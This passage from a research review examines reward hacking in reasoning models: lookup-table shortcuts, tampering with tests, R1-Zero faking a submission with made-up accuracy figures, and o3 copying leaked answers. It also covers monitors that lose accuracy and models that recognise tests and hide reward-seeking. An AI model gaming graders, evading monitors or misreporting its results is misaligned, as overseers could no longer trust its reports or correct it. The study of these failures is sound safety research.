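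The 43% rise outside coding is therefore better evidence of a changed disposition than the 301% rise, though it also depends partly on ability. To withhold a rating link from an angry customer, a model must infer that the customer would leave a bad rating. The later models mentioned such facts more often in their reasoning, but the earlier models may have used the same facts without writing them down.

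The pairs also differ in more than reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Some of the later models were also trained against reward models on a wider range of tasks, and R1, unlike R1-Zero, had an imitation stage. The later OLMo model was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The earlier one had already imitated reasoning written by QwQ-32B and R1, both products of reinforcement learning, which might be why the OLMo pair shows the smallest rise. So the study measures the combined effect of all the training that turns a model into a reasoning model. That training makes hacking more common, and some of the increase appears where little skill is needed.

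### More time to reason

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget usually lets it solve more problems without changing its training. If ability alone drove hacking, a larger budget should also increase hacking.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that more reasoning had only a weak effect on hacking. They compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, this meant about 2,500 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 16,000 at high effort. All six hacked more at high effort, but for three the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

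With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models hacked at least as often as at any other reasoning level. These hacks needed no deliberation, which suggests habit more than planning. Reasoning may have given the models a chance to reconsider.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of effort on one kind of puzzle. They gave models descriptions of trains, told them which ones went east, and asked for a rule that explained the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can avoid the puzzle by listing the eastbound trains by name, which is equivalent to the lookup table for the date function. A check that only tests whether each train gets the right label will accept this list.

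Helff and colleagues detected such lists by checking each answer a second time after renaming every train and car. The rule about red cars still works under the new names, but a list of the old names fails. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second.

The experiment used 1,000 of these puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort, and more than 80 at high effort. The share of the hardest puzzles it solved honestly also rose, from 8% to 44%. Listing trains takes no skill, so the model can't have needed the extra reasoning to carry out the exploit. More probably, it needed the reasoning to think of the exploit, or to conclude that it was not going to find the rule.

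### Which models list the trains

Helff and colleagues report shortcuts only in models trained on verifiable rewards. The table gives their results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column, calculated from their figures, takes the puzzles a model did not solve with a genuine rule and gives the share on which it used a shortcut.

| Model | Solved with a genuine rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts among the rest |
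|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | under 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 76% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4o failed on nearly all of these puzzles but never used the exploit of listing the trains, though it easily could have. GPT-5 Nano was barely better at finding rules but listed the trains on about three-quarters of the puzzles. GPT-5, the most able model, almost never did so, even when it failed. Ability therefore predicts these results poorly, and if anything the smaller models in the GPT-5 family hacked more. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models understand the purpose of the task less well.

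The division between models trained on verifiable rewards and the others is less clear than Helff and colleagues suggest. Two of the OLMo-3 models had such training and used no shortcuts, while GPT-5 Nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts in the study. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so Helff and colleagues had to presume how its models were trained. The comparison group also includes Mistral's Ministral 3 models, which they classify as trained against a judge rather than automatic checks. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral trained the reasoning versions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so this group is not free of reinforcement learning. About half of the Ministral models' answers were not valid logic programs, which left fewer chances for a shortcut to pass.

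Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 32B comes closer to holding ability fixed. OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training but more of it, and produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo-3 produced none. Both models solved 11% of the medium puzzles and 2% of the hardest, and OLMo-3.1 did worse on the easier ones. The extra training seems to have led to the shortcuts without making the model better at the puzzles, though 13 is a small number.

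Shortcuts were also much more common on harder puzzles. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 458 in the ten harder levels and 40 in the ten easier ones.

### Changing only the grader

To test causation directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train puzzles, using OLMo-3's published method. They rewarded one copy with the loose check and the other with the strict check, and left everything else the same. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the maximum reward was 10.

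For the first 250 steps, the copy trained on the loose check scored about equally well on both checks. After that, its score on the loose check kept rising while its score on the strict check levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the copy trained on the strict check, the gap stayed near zero.

This is the most direct evidence that the reward itself can teach a model to hack. Both copies started with the same ability and trained for the same number of steps, so the amount of reinforcement learning and the skill it added were not enough to produce shortcuts without the weak grader. The timing also fits the selection arithmetic, in which an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly.

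The experiment is limited to one small model and one kind of puzzle, with a single run for each check. Helff and colleagues also measured the gap only on the kind of puzzle used in training, so the result does not show how the strictly trained copy would behave if it were later graded loosely on a different task.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly varied the grader, using language models as judges. How often the starting model used an exploit was a better predictor of whether that exploit would grow when combined with how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Differences in starting ability can't explain this, because runs with different judges began from the same checkpoints.

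### Hacking that grows while correct answers decline

If greater ability caused hacking, the two should rise together. In several small experiments, training made hacking more common while correct answers became rarer.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on number puzzles with a test that the models could tamper with. Only two learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzles instead, even though the same exploit would have earned them the reward. After finetuning on solutions that included a few hacks, more models learned to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in 96% of its answers. As hacking spread, honest performance stopped improving in some models and got worse in others.

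*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a starker case, using the task in which the grader checks only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer. Training with GRPO raised the share of answers the grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

Growing skill cannot explain hacking in these runs. But a drop in correct answers does not prove that the models had lost the ability to produce them, as probes of Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models showed. The models are also small, and the researchers built in the loopholes, so the runs show that training can cause hacking but not how much of the hacking by leading models it explains.

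### Models with similar success rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares models on longer tasks and measures success and hacking separately. The models use a shell and Python to clean data, search logs, speed up code or rebuild lost records. A grader outside the model's reach recomputes the results to check whether the work is right. A separate set of rules, applied to the logs, determines whether the model used an exploit, so a run can count as both correct and a hack.

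The comparison most relevant to training is between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training Thaman describes as focused on SFT, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The gap was at least 11 percentage points in all four kinds of task. The two models had similar success rates, 77.8% and 81.2%, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

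In one run, R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a prediction model. It read the submission checker and worked out that the checker never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

Thaman does not treat the comparison as a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. R1-Zero never had the finetuning that teaches a model to behave like a helpful assistant. V3 may hack less because that finetuning discouraged hacking, rather than because reinforcement learning made R1-Zero hack more.

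Other models in the benchmark show that the rest of the training can matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9% and used one in 11.8% of cases. Thaman notes that within each of four companies, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning hacked more. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is older than the Claude 4.5 models it is compared with, which were also trained partly with reinforcement learning.

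Thaman also found hacking on tasks that the model could have done honestly. In a log-searching task that takes about eight honest steps, o3 came across a file containing the answers and copied them in two. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task properly. Across all 13 models, closing this and other loopholes cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate went only from 83.2% to 82.8%. If models had copied answers mainly because they couldn't find them, success should have fallen further. (The argument doesn't cover fabricated results, which never counted as successes.)

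### Harder tasks and weaker models

Task difficulty also affects how often models hack. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and misleading extra files, but kept the same exploits available. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, V3's from 0.6% to 3.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2%. An increase as small as Opus 4.5's could be chance, but chance could not explain why all 13 rates rose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that most models hacked more as tasks got harder.

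A task is hard only relative to a model's ability, so these results suggest that a more able model should hack less on any given task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming projects, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the difference between the scores on the visible and hidden tests. Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but the less able models did much worse on the hidden ones.

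This measure can't distinguish a cheat from an honest failure. A date function that ignores leap years by mistake might pass every visible test and fail the hidden ones. Some cases were plainly hacks, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. But a weak model that fails to make the parts of its program work together gets the same score as one that cheats, so the trend may mostly reflect skill.

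The effect of ability therefore depends on how difficult the exploit and the honest task are. Greater ability can raise the hacking rate when the exploit is difficult, as in the hard programming problems, because the model becomes able to carry it out. It can lower the rate when the exploit is easy and the honest task is difficult. Developers also give more able models harder tasks, which could keep hacking common even as the models improve.

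### Evidence from Gemini that imitation matters more

Results from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* point away from reinforcement learning as the cause. Researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, finetuned them on Gemini's usual SFT data, and compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and the other later stages.

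The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often a model made the wrong choice in a moral dilemma, and whether it noticed that it was in a test
- how often it refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones
- its behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users
- its score on ODCV, an existing safety benchmark
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it could not edit

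The two versions were "remarkably similar" across these tests, including the one for reward hacking. The researchers had not expected this. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

If the released models are also more able, this result counts against both explanations of hacking, because the cheating rate did not change much despite the reinforcement learning and any skill it added. But the later training might have taught the models to exploit tests while safety training in the same stages taught them not to, and these effects could have cancelled out.

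Google DeepMind warns against applying the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. The automatic raters that judged the user prompts probably produced many false positives. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, in which case other companies' models could differ. Others asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, and whether the SFT data and settings matched those used for the released models. The evidence on hacking also comes from a single environment, where the most obvious exploit, editing the timing script, was impossible.

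An SFT-only model may also inherit the effects of reinforcement learning from its teacher, the fully trained model whose responses it imitates. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* tested this by finetuning Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with answers from different teachers. The student picked up two traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers: a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026 and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. It did not pick up these traits when the answers came from the models that OLMo's developers had used.

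Deleting the examples that seemed responsible had almost no effect. For the trait of doubting the date, these were the prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with the other teachers' answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

This follow-up did not study reward hacking. If hacking passes from teacher to student in the same way, a model could hack because of reinforcement learning that it never went through. The Gemini result would then show where in Gemini's own training the behaviour entered, but not where it came from. The OLMo pair has the same problem, because the earlier model had been trained to imitate QwQ-32B and R1.

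### From ability to motive

If hacking rises with training, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that should increase our confidence that the model has learned a general drive for reward. We compare how likely the rise would be if the model had learned such a drive with how likely it would be if the model had not.

A rise in hacking is very likely if training has produced a drive for reward, but it is also likely without one, because greater ability, narrow habits and flawed training tasks can each produce it. If we start from even odds and use illustrative likelihoods of 0.9 with a drive and 0.8 without, the probability of a drive after seeing the rise is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Any pair of likelihoods this close together would leave our belief almost unchanged.

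A rise in ability alone tells us even less, since every account of outcome-based training predicts it.

Comparisons that hold ability fixed are somewhat better evidence of a drive, because they rule out greater ability as the cause of the rise in hacking. The revealed-score setting, the two OLMo-3 models and the DeepSeek pair all come close to holding ability fixed. If this lowers the chance that hacking would rise without a drive from 0.8 to 0.6, the same calculation gives a 60% chance of a drive. The figure is no higher because narrow habits could also explain the rise.

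To learn more about whether a model has a drive for reward, researchers need an observation that would be unlikely without one. Suppose they convince the model that its grader now rewards something different, and its behaviour changes to match. If the probability of this change is 70% with the drive and 20% without it, seeing the change raises the probability that the model has the drive from 50% to 78%.

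| Observation | Probability with a drive | Probability without | Belief if observed | Belief if not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rises with training | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Hacking rises with ability held fixed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Behaviour follows beliefs about the grader | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% | 27% |

Given these numbers, finding no rise in hacking would change our minds more than finding one, because a rise is very likely if the model has a drive for reward. The Gemini result would therefore be substantial evidence against such a drive if it held in many environments and the SFT data did not contain a teacher's habits.

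Ability can also confound a test of beliefs, since a more able model may be better at acting on any new belief. OpenAI's tests of checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run partly address this problem. The model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during the run, while its sensitivity to the preferences of others stayed comparatively flat. A general improvement in acting on beliefs would not explain that difference.

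## Can skill rise without hacking?

To learn whether outcome-based training can raise skill without teaching a model to hack, researchers can train the model on sound tests and then give it weak ones. Helff and colleagues did the first step with their stricter check. *Steering RL Training* did both.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming puzzles from LeetCode. The prompt named the function that would test each solution, and the model could replace that function by writing its own with the same name. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. During training, it discovered this loophole in every run after about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards it hacked on about 79% of new problems.

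The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same puzzles with the loophole closed. When they later gave this copy problems with the loophole open, it almost never used the loophole. The two copies differed only in whether an exploit could earn reward during training, so the hacking came from the flawed test and not from pressure to pass tests alone.

The result is narrow because the researchers used a small model with its reasoning switched off, and tested only one exploit, which the second copy never had a chance to discover.

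### Which errors teach a model to hack

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass rewards a wrong answer, and a false failure rejects a correct one.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when these mistakes are random. Let *J* be the chance that a correct answer passes minus the chance that a wrong one does. If *p* is the share of wrong attempts, then under GRPO

d*p*/d*t* = −*η*(*J*/*σ*)*p*²(1 − *p*)²

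where *η* sets the speed of learning and *σ* is the spread of the rewards. Every other term is positive, so *J* alone determines the direction. A grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.6, and the model still learns, only more slowly. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over.

This holds only if the grader is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. Suppose the grader for the date function passes 10% of wrong programs. If it does so at random, each wrong program has a 10% chance of passing, and the correct function is always more likely to pass. But if the 10% are all lookup tables, which pass every time, then a lookup table gets the same reward as the correct function. The error rate starts out the same, but the model can learn to write more lookup tables, which raises it.

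Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, using a grader whose errors they controlled.

| Error built into the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
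| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Passes anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The false failures did little lasting harm because the model learned to avoid the format that triggered them. The two keywords had different effects because of what the model wrote with them. It put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly did the sum properly, but with "python" it wrote imitation code and made up the output, so training rewarded it for abandoning arithmetic.

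In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 85.6% with a sound grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Random errors can still do harm. One Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of questions had their rewards flipped, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

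Some real test suites pass many wrong programs without models learning to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. Some copies had the original tests, about three per problem, and the others had about a hundred generated ones. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the programs they wrongly passed had real bugs. But on new problems, the two groups finished within 0.2 points of each other. The false passes did not become more common over 400 steps, and the model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, so they look like ordinary mistakes that the tests missed.

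In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a reason why some false passes spread and others do not. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and had the grader accept one wrong answer to each. They kept the grader's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start of training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, it averaged 16%, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

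This happens because one set of parameters handles every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others too, and each problem where it is marked wrong makes it less likely everywhere. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. Training on the other problems therefore discourages exploiting a missed bug in one problem's tests, but it does little to discourage an exploit that works on nearly every task, such as ending the program before the tests run.

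A developer should therefore start with the exploits that work everywhere. Li and colleagues' model reached accuracies up to 38 points apart after two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The protection against isolated errors is also limited. With large enough training steps, even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem became more common.

### Better graders

Developers cannot write exact tests for most medical or scientific questions, so they often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader model checks each response against. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two such graders. GPT-4o-mini's grades matched those of a panel of three stronger models on 76–83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92%.

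At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the model's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected.

| Subject | Weaker grader, start to end | Stronger grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The stronger grader also produced the more skilled model. Training with the weaker grader raised the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, to 0.293, but the model then lost a quarter of the gain. With the stronger grader, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended. Reducing exploitation did not reduce skill here, though the stronger grader costs much more to run.

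A better grader could not make up for what the rubric left out. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 78.4% of prompts, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of its gains came on criteria that check whether something is present, which a model can satisfy by writing more. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its scores may not have captured the same decline.

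Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found similar padding in a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. A model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. One grader checked only whether the facts the model cited were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite about eight facts when only three mattered, and its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 while the grader's score was 0.94. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87.

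Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each grader ranked a worse explanation above a better one, and whether its scores tended to be too generous. These measurements and a short pilot run together predicted which graders the model would exploit, but did not reliably predict how much damage the exploitation would do.

### Penalties, screening and audits

If a developer can't repair the grader, a separate monitor might catch the hacks. *Steering RL Training* compared two ways to use such a monitor while leaving the loophole open. The first, a penalty, subtracted as many points from a flagged attempt as a correct answer earned. The second, screening, dropped flagged attempts from training.

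With a monitor that was always right, hacking fell to about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both models also became better at programming than the copy trained with the loophole closed. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a realistic monitor, caught 85–95% of hacks during training, but only about half of its judgments were correct. Penalizing the attempts it flagged kept hacking low, but its many false alarms also penalized legitimate code, and the model learned significantly less. When the monitor screened attempts instead, the model learned to hack in two of three runs. A probe of the model's internal activity worked better. Used as a penalty, it eliminated hacking with only 80% accuracy, whereas hacking still emerged in one run with an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate.

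A penalty can fail even if the monitor catches most hacks. Suppose a pass earns one point, the penalty is one point, and the monitor catches 90% of hacks without false alarms. A hack then earns 0.1 points on average, so training still reinforces hacks if honest attempts pass less than 10% of the time, and makes them rarer if honest attempts pass more often. A larger penalty would keep training from reinforcing hacks, but it would also take more points from any honest attempt the monitor flagged by mistake.

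A monitor needs information beyond the training scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no calculation on the record of prompts, answers and scores can identify which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would be the same if they were all correct.

Audits supply the missing information by checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In the digit-replacement task, ordinary training left only 2.2% of answers correct. The researchers added a correction that made audited hacks less likely without slowing the rise in the pass rate. Correct answers replaced the hacks and reached 97.2%. Auditing only a quarter of accepted answers was nearly as effective, at 95.2%. These audits were always right, which is harder to achieve when checking a large software project than when checking twelve digits.

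### Demonstrations and beneficial traits

Demonstrations of good work can also provide information that the tests lack. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced VARL, a method that trains a second model to distinguish demonstrations from the main model's output. The reward is the test result, 1 or 0, multiplied by the second model's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. An honest solution that passes and looks like a demonstration might earn 0.5, while a hack that passes but looks nothing like one might earn 0.02.

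Damani and colleagues tried this on Countdown-Code, the number puzzles whose test a model can tamper with. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy from training on the true reward, with a hacking rate of 1%. Ordinary outcome-based training produced hacking rates above 96%, even with a constraint that kept the model close to its starting point. Training on the demonstrations alone produced little hacking but hardly improved accuracy, so the gain in skill depended on the test result.

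The demonstrations here came from OpenAI's o4-mini, although the method is usually described as learning from human examples. Only 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks, which was rare enough for VARL to tolerate. Hacking began to spread around step 30 and then fell back, probably because the second model had learned to recognise it as typical of the model in training. If most demonstrations had contained hacks, the second model would have pushed the model in training towards hacking. Damani and colleagues also warn that training two models against each other can be unstable.

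OpenAI has tried to change a model's general behaviour instead of correcting particular rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of data into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The data were realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of reward hacking, than a model with the same starting point and the same computing power. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking.

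Most of the training was the same for both models, so reinforcement learning does not have to produce a fixed amount of hacking. But the announcement gives no scores for mathematics or programming, so it is unclear how much skill, if any, was lost in reducing hacking. Better scores on hacking tests also do not show how the model would behave after a long run on tasks with an easy exploit.

### Hacking without a rewarded hack

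Sound grading may not always prevent reward hacking. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a 2025 experiment in which hacking rose even though every training example ended in an honest solution.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand and ended up with 146 examples. They then trained the model to give the same responses without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training.

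The proposed mechanism is that training reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer. In half of the examples, the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. In one example, it considered working around an incorrect test before deciding to write the correct logic. Trained without the instruction in the prompt, the model learned to raise such ideas on its own, and it sometimes acted on them in new problems.

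Results from other models support this explanation. GPT-4o also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked less, but they started with high rates, so the honest endings probably affected them more than the reasoning did. Every model hacked more than it did when the instruction was kept during training, so the effect is unlikely to have come only from hidden quirks that pass between copies of the same model.

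The experiment is limited evidence about outcome-based training because it used supervised finetuning. The effect also depended on removing an instruction that had encouraged hacking. When the researchers left the instruction in, the same honest examples reduced hacking. They say the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They also did not train on the answers alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. A reader commented on the post that removing the hacks made the training data differ from the test problems.

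A milder version of the effect may have appeared under real reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, the perfect screen removed every hack, but hacking still rose to 0.9%. Some attempts solved the problem correctly and also tried to replace the tests. These did not count as hacks, so training continued to reward them, and the model tried to replace the tests more often.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates responses under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if the instructions had permitted it. This kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests or overwrite the evaluation code, without any change to the reward. However, the method can reduce skill, and its developers acknowledge in a discussion of it that it sometimes lowers the true reward compared with standard training.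 Inoculation prompting, which invites hacking during training and drops the invitation afterwards, gave uneven protection against hacking in *Steering RL Training*.

### Subtler exploits and more capable models

These methods might become less effective as models improve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that adding a monitor to a grader only creates another imperfect reward, which the model will still maximise. Extra checks can make an exploit harder to find, but the intended behaviour may still not score highest. A stronger model searches more effectively, so it may find flaws that a small model never does.

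Several findings fit this argument:

- In the *Steering RL Training* runs where hacking took hold, the monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run the model's responses grew much longer, and the judge was worse at checking long responses. The number of runs was too small to show that the model had learned to evade the monitor.
- Gupta and Joshi cite a grader, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. That study did not involve training.
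- Zhang cites research on long programming tasks in which the gap between apparent and real success widened by 28 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code.

Other evidence suggests that skill and hacking need not become harder to separate as models improve. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploitation of the weaker grader started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had in the 7-billion-parameter model. Better models also make better graders. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on about 93% of criteria, compared with 76–83% for GPT-4o-mini. The low cheating rates Gray Swan found in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models suggest that some developers have combined high skill with little visible hacking, though outsiders can't tell how.

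The argument that raising skill without hacking gets harder seems stronger for long tasks. A grader can improve along with the model, but checking a large program thoroughly still takes a lot of work, and one overlooked exploit can spread if it works on many tasks. The experiments with Mahmoud and colleagues' larger models also used the same task throughout, whereas developers give more capable models harder work.

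Most cases where skill rose without hacking come from models that may be unusually easy to keep from hacking. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. EleutherAI, which had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to hack, switched to GPT-OSS for its later work. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of graders for long agentic tasks, where evaluators have seen some of the most elaborate hacks.

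## Does the model act on what it believes the grader rewards?

When every test is sound, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval submits the same date function as one that optimizes for working code. When tests are weak, a model might submit a lookup table of test answers because it is optimizing for approval or because of a narrow habit. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to change what the model believes about the grader, hold everything else fixed, and see whether its behaviour changes.

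Højmark and colleagues found that models recognize the obvious test of whether they act on a grader's preferences, which is to describe those preferences in the prompt. When a prompt set the grader's preferred coding style against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the user's style. Another model sided with users after reasoning that graders would reward that choice. A reward-seeking model can therefore side with users in this test and go undetected.

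The team instead changed the models' beliefs through training. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), researchers train a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a false claim as true. The model learns the claim as background knowledge, and nothing in the later prompt hints at an experiment.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method needs a choice that has no right answer. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "list comprehension" or with a longer "for-loop", and the result is the same. The experiment then has four steps:

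1. Researchers describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers for-loops. A language model expands this into about 4,600 documents for each authority.
2. They finetune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They finetune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

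The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not how AI models respond, because a copy could otherwise simply imitate the models described.

Let *f* stand for using comprehensions and ¬*f* for using for-loops. If *G* is the grader, *D* is the other authority, and a subscript marks what each prefers, the measure is

gap = *R*(*G*<sub>*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − *R*(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *D*<sub>*f*</sub>)

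where *R* is the share of programs with comprehensions from the copy that holds those beliefs. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The table gives illustrative rates for three imaginary models.

| What the model follows | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
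| Its users | 25% | 85% | −60 points |
| Its own habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A gap of zero has two possible meanings, because a model that gave the grader and the users equal weight would also show none.

Percentage points are a poor unit when a model already has a strong habit. A model that uses comprehensions 98% of the time can increase its rate by only two points, however strongly the grader's preferences influence it. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts the same as a rise from 50% to about 92%, since both multiply the odds by 11. The first model in the table has a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

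The experiment includes a second authority because a simpler version failed. At first, Højmark and colleagues gave a model one authority's preference at a time. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, even when they had trained the model to please a particular one. This happened because the model inferred one authority's preference from another's, which they call belief transfer. After training on documents in which EU law required comprehensions, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded in its reasoning that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. An honest model could similarly infer that if the grader rewards comprehensions, users probably like them too. Documents in which users want the opposite block that inference.

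### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run that was part of OpenAI's o3 training. The run was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

The three style choices were comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops when one occurs. The four authorities were the grader, people who use language models to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. EU law served as a control, using an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act" that should have little influence on a model. With six pairs of authorities, three styles, and two directions for each pair, the team needed 36 finetuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

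Each model then completed 14 coding evaluations. Four were programming tasks, two of which included a promise or a moral dilemma. The other ten placed a small programming task inside a scenario about misconduct, such as deciding whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor. The team chose these scenarios because it expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. It scored only the style of the code.

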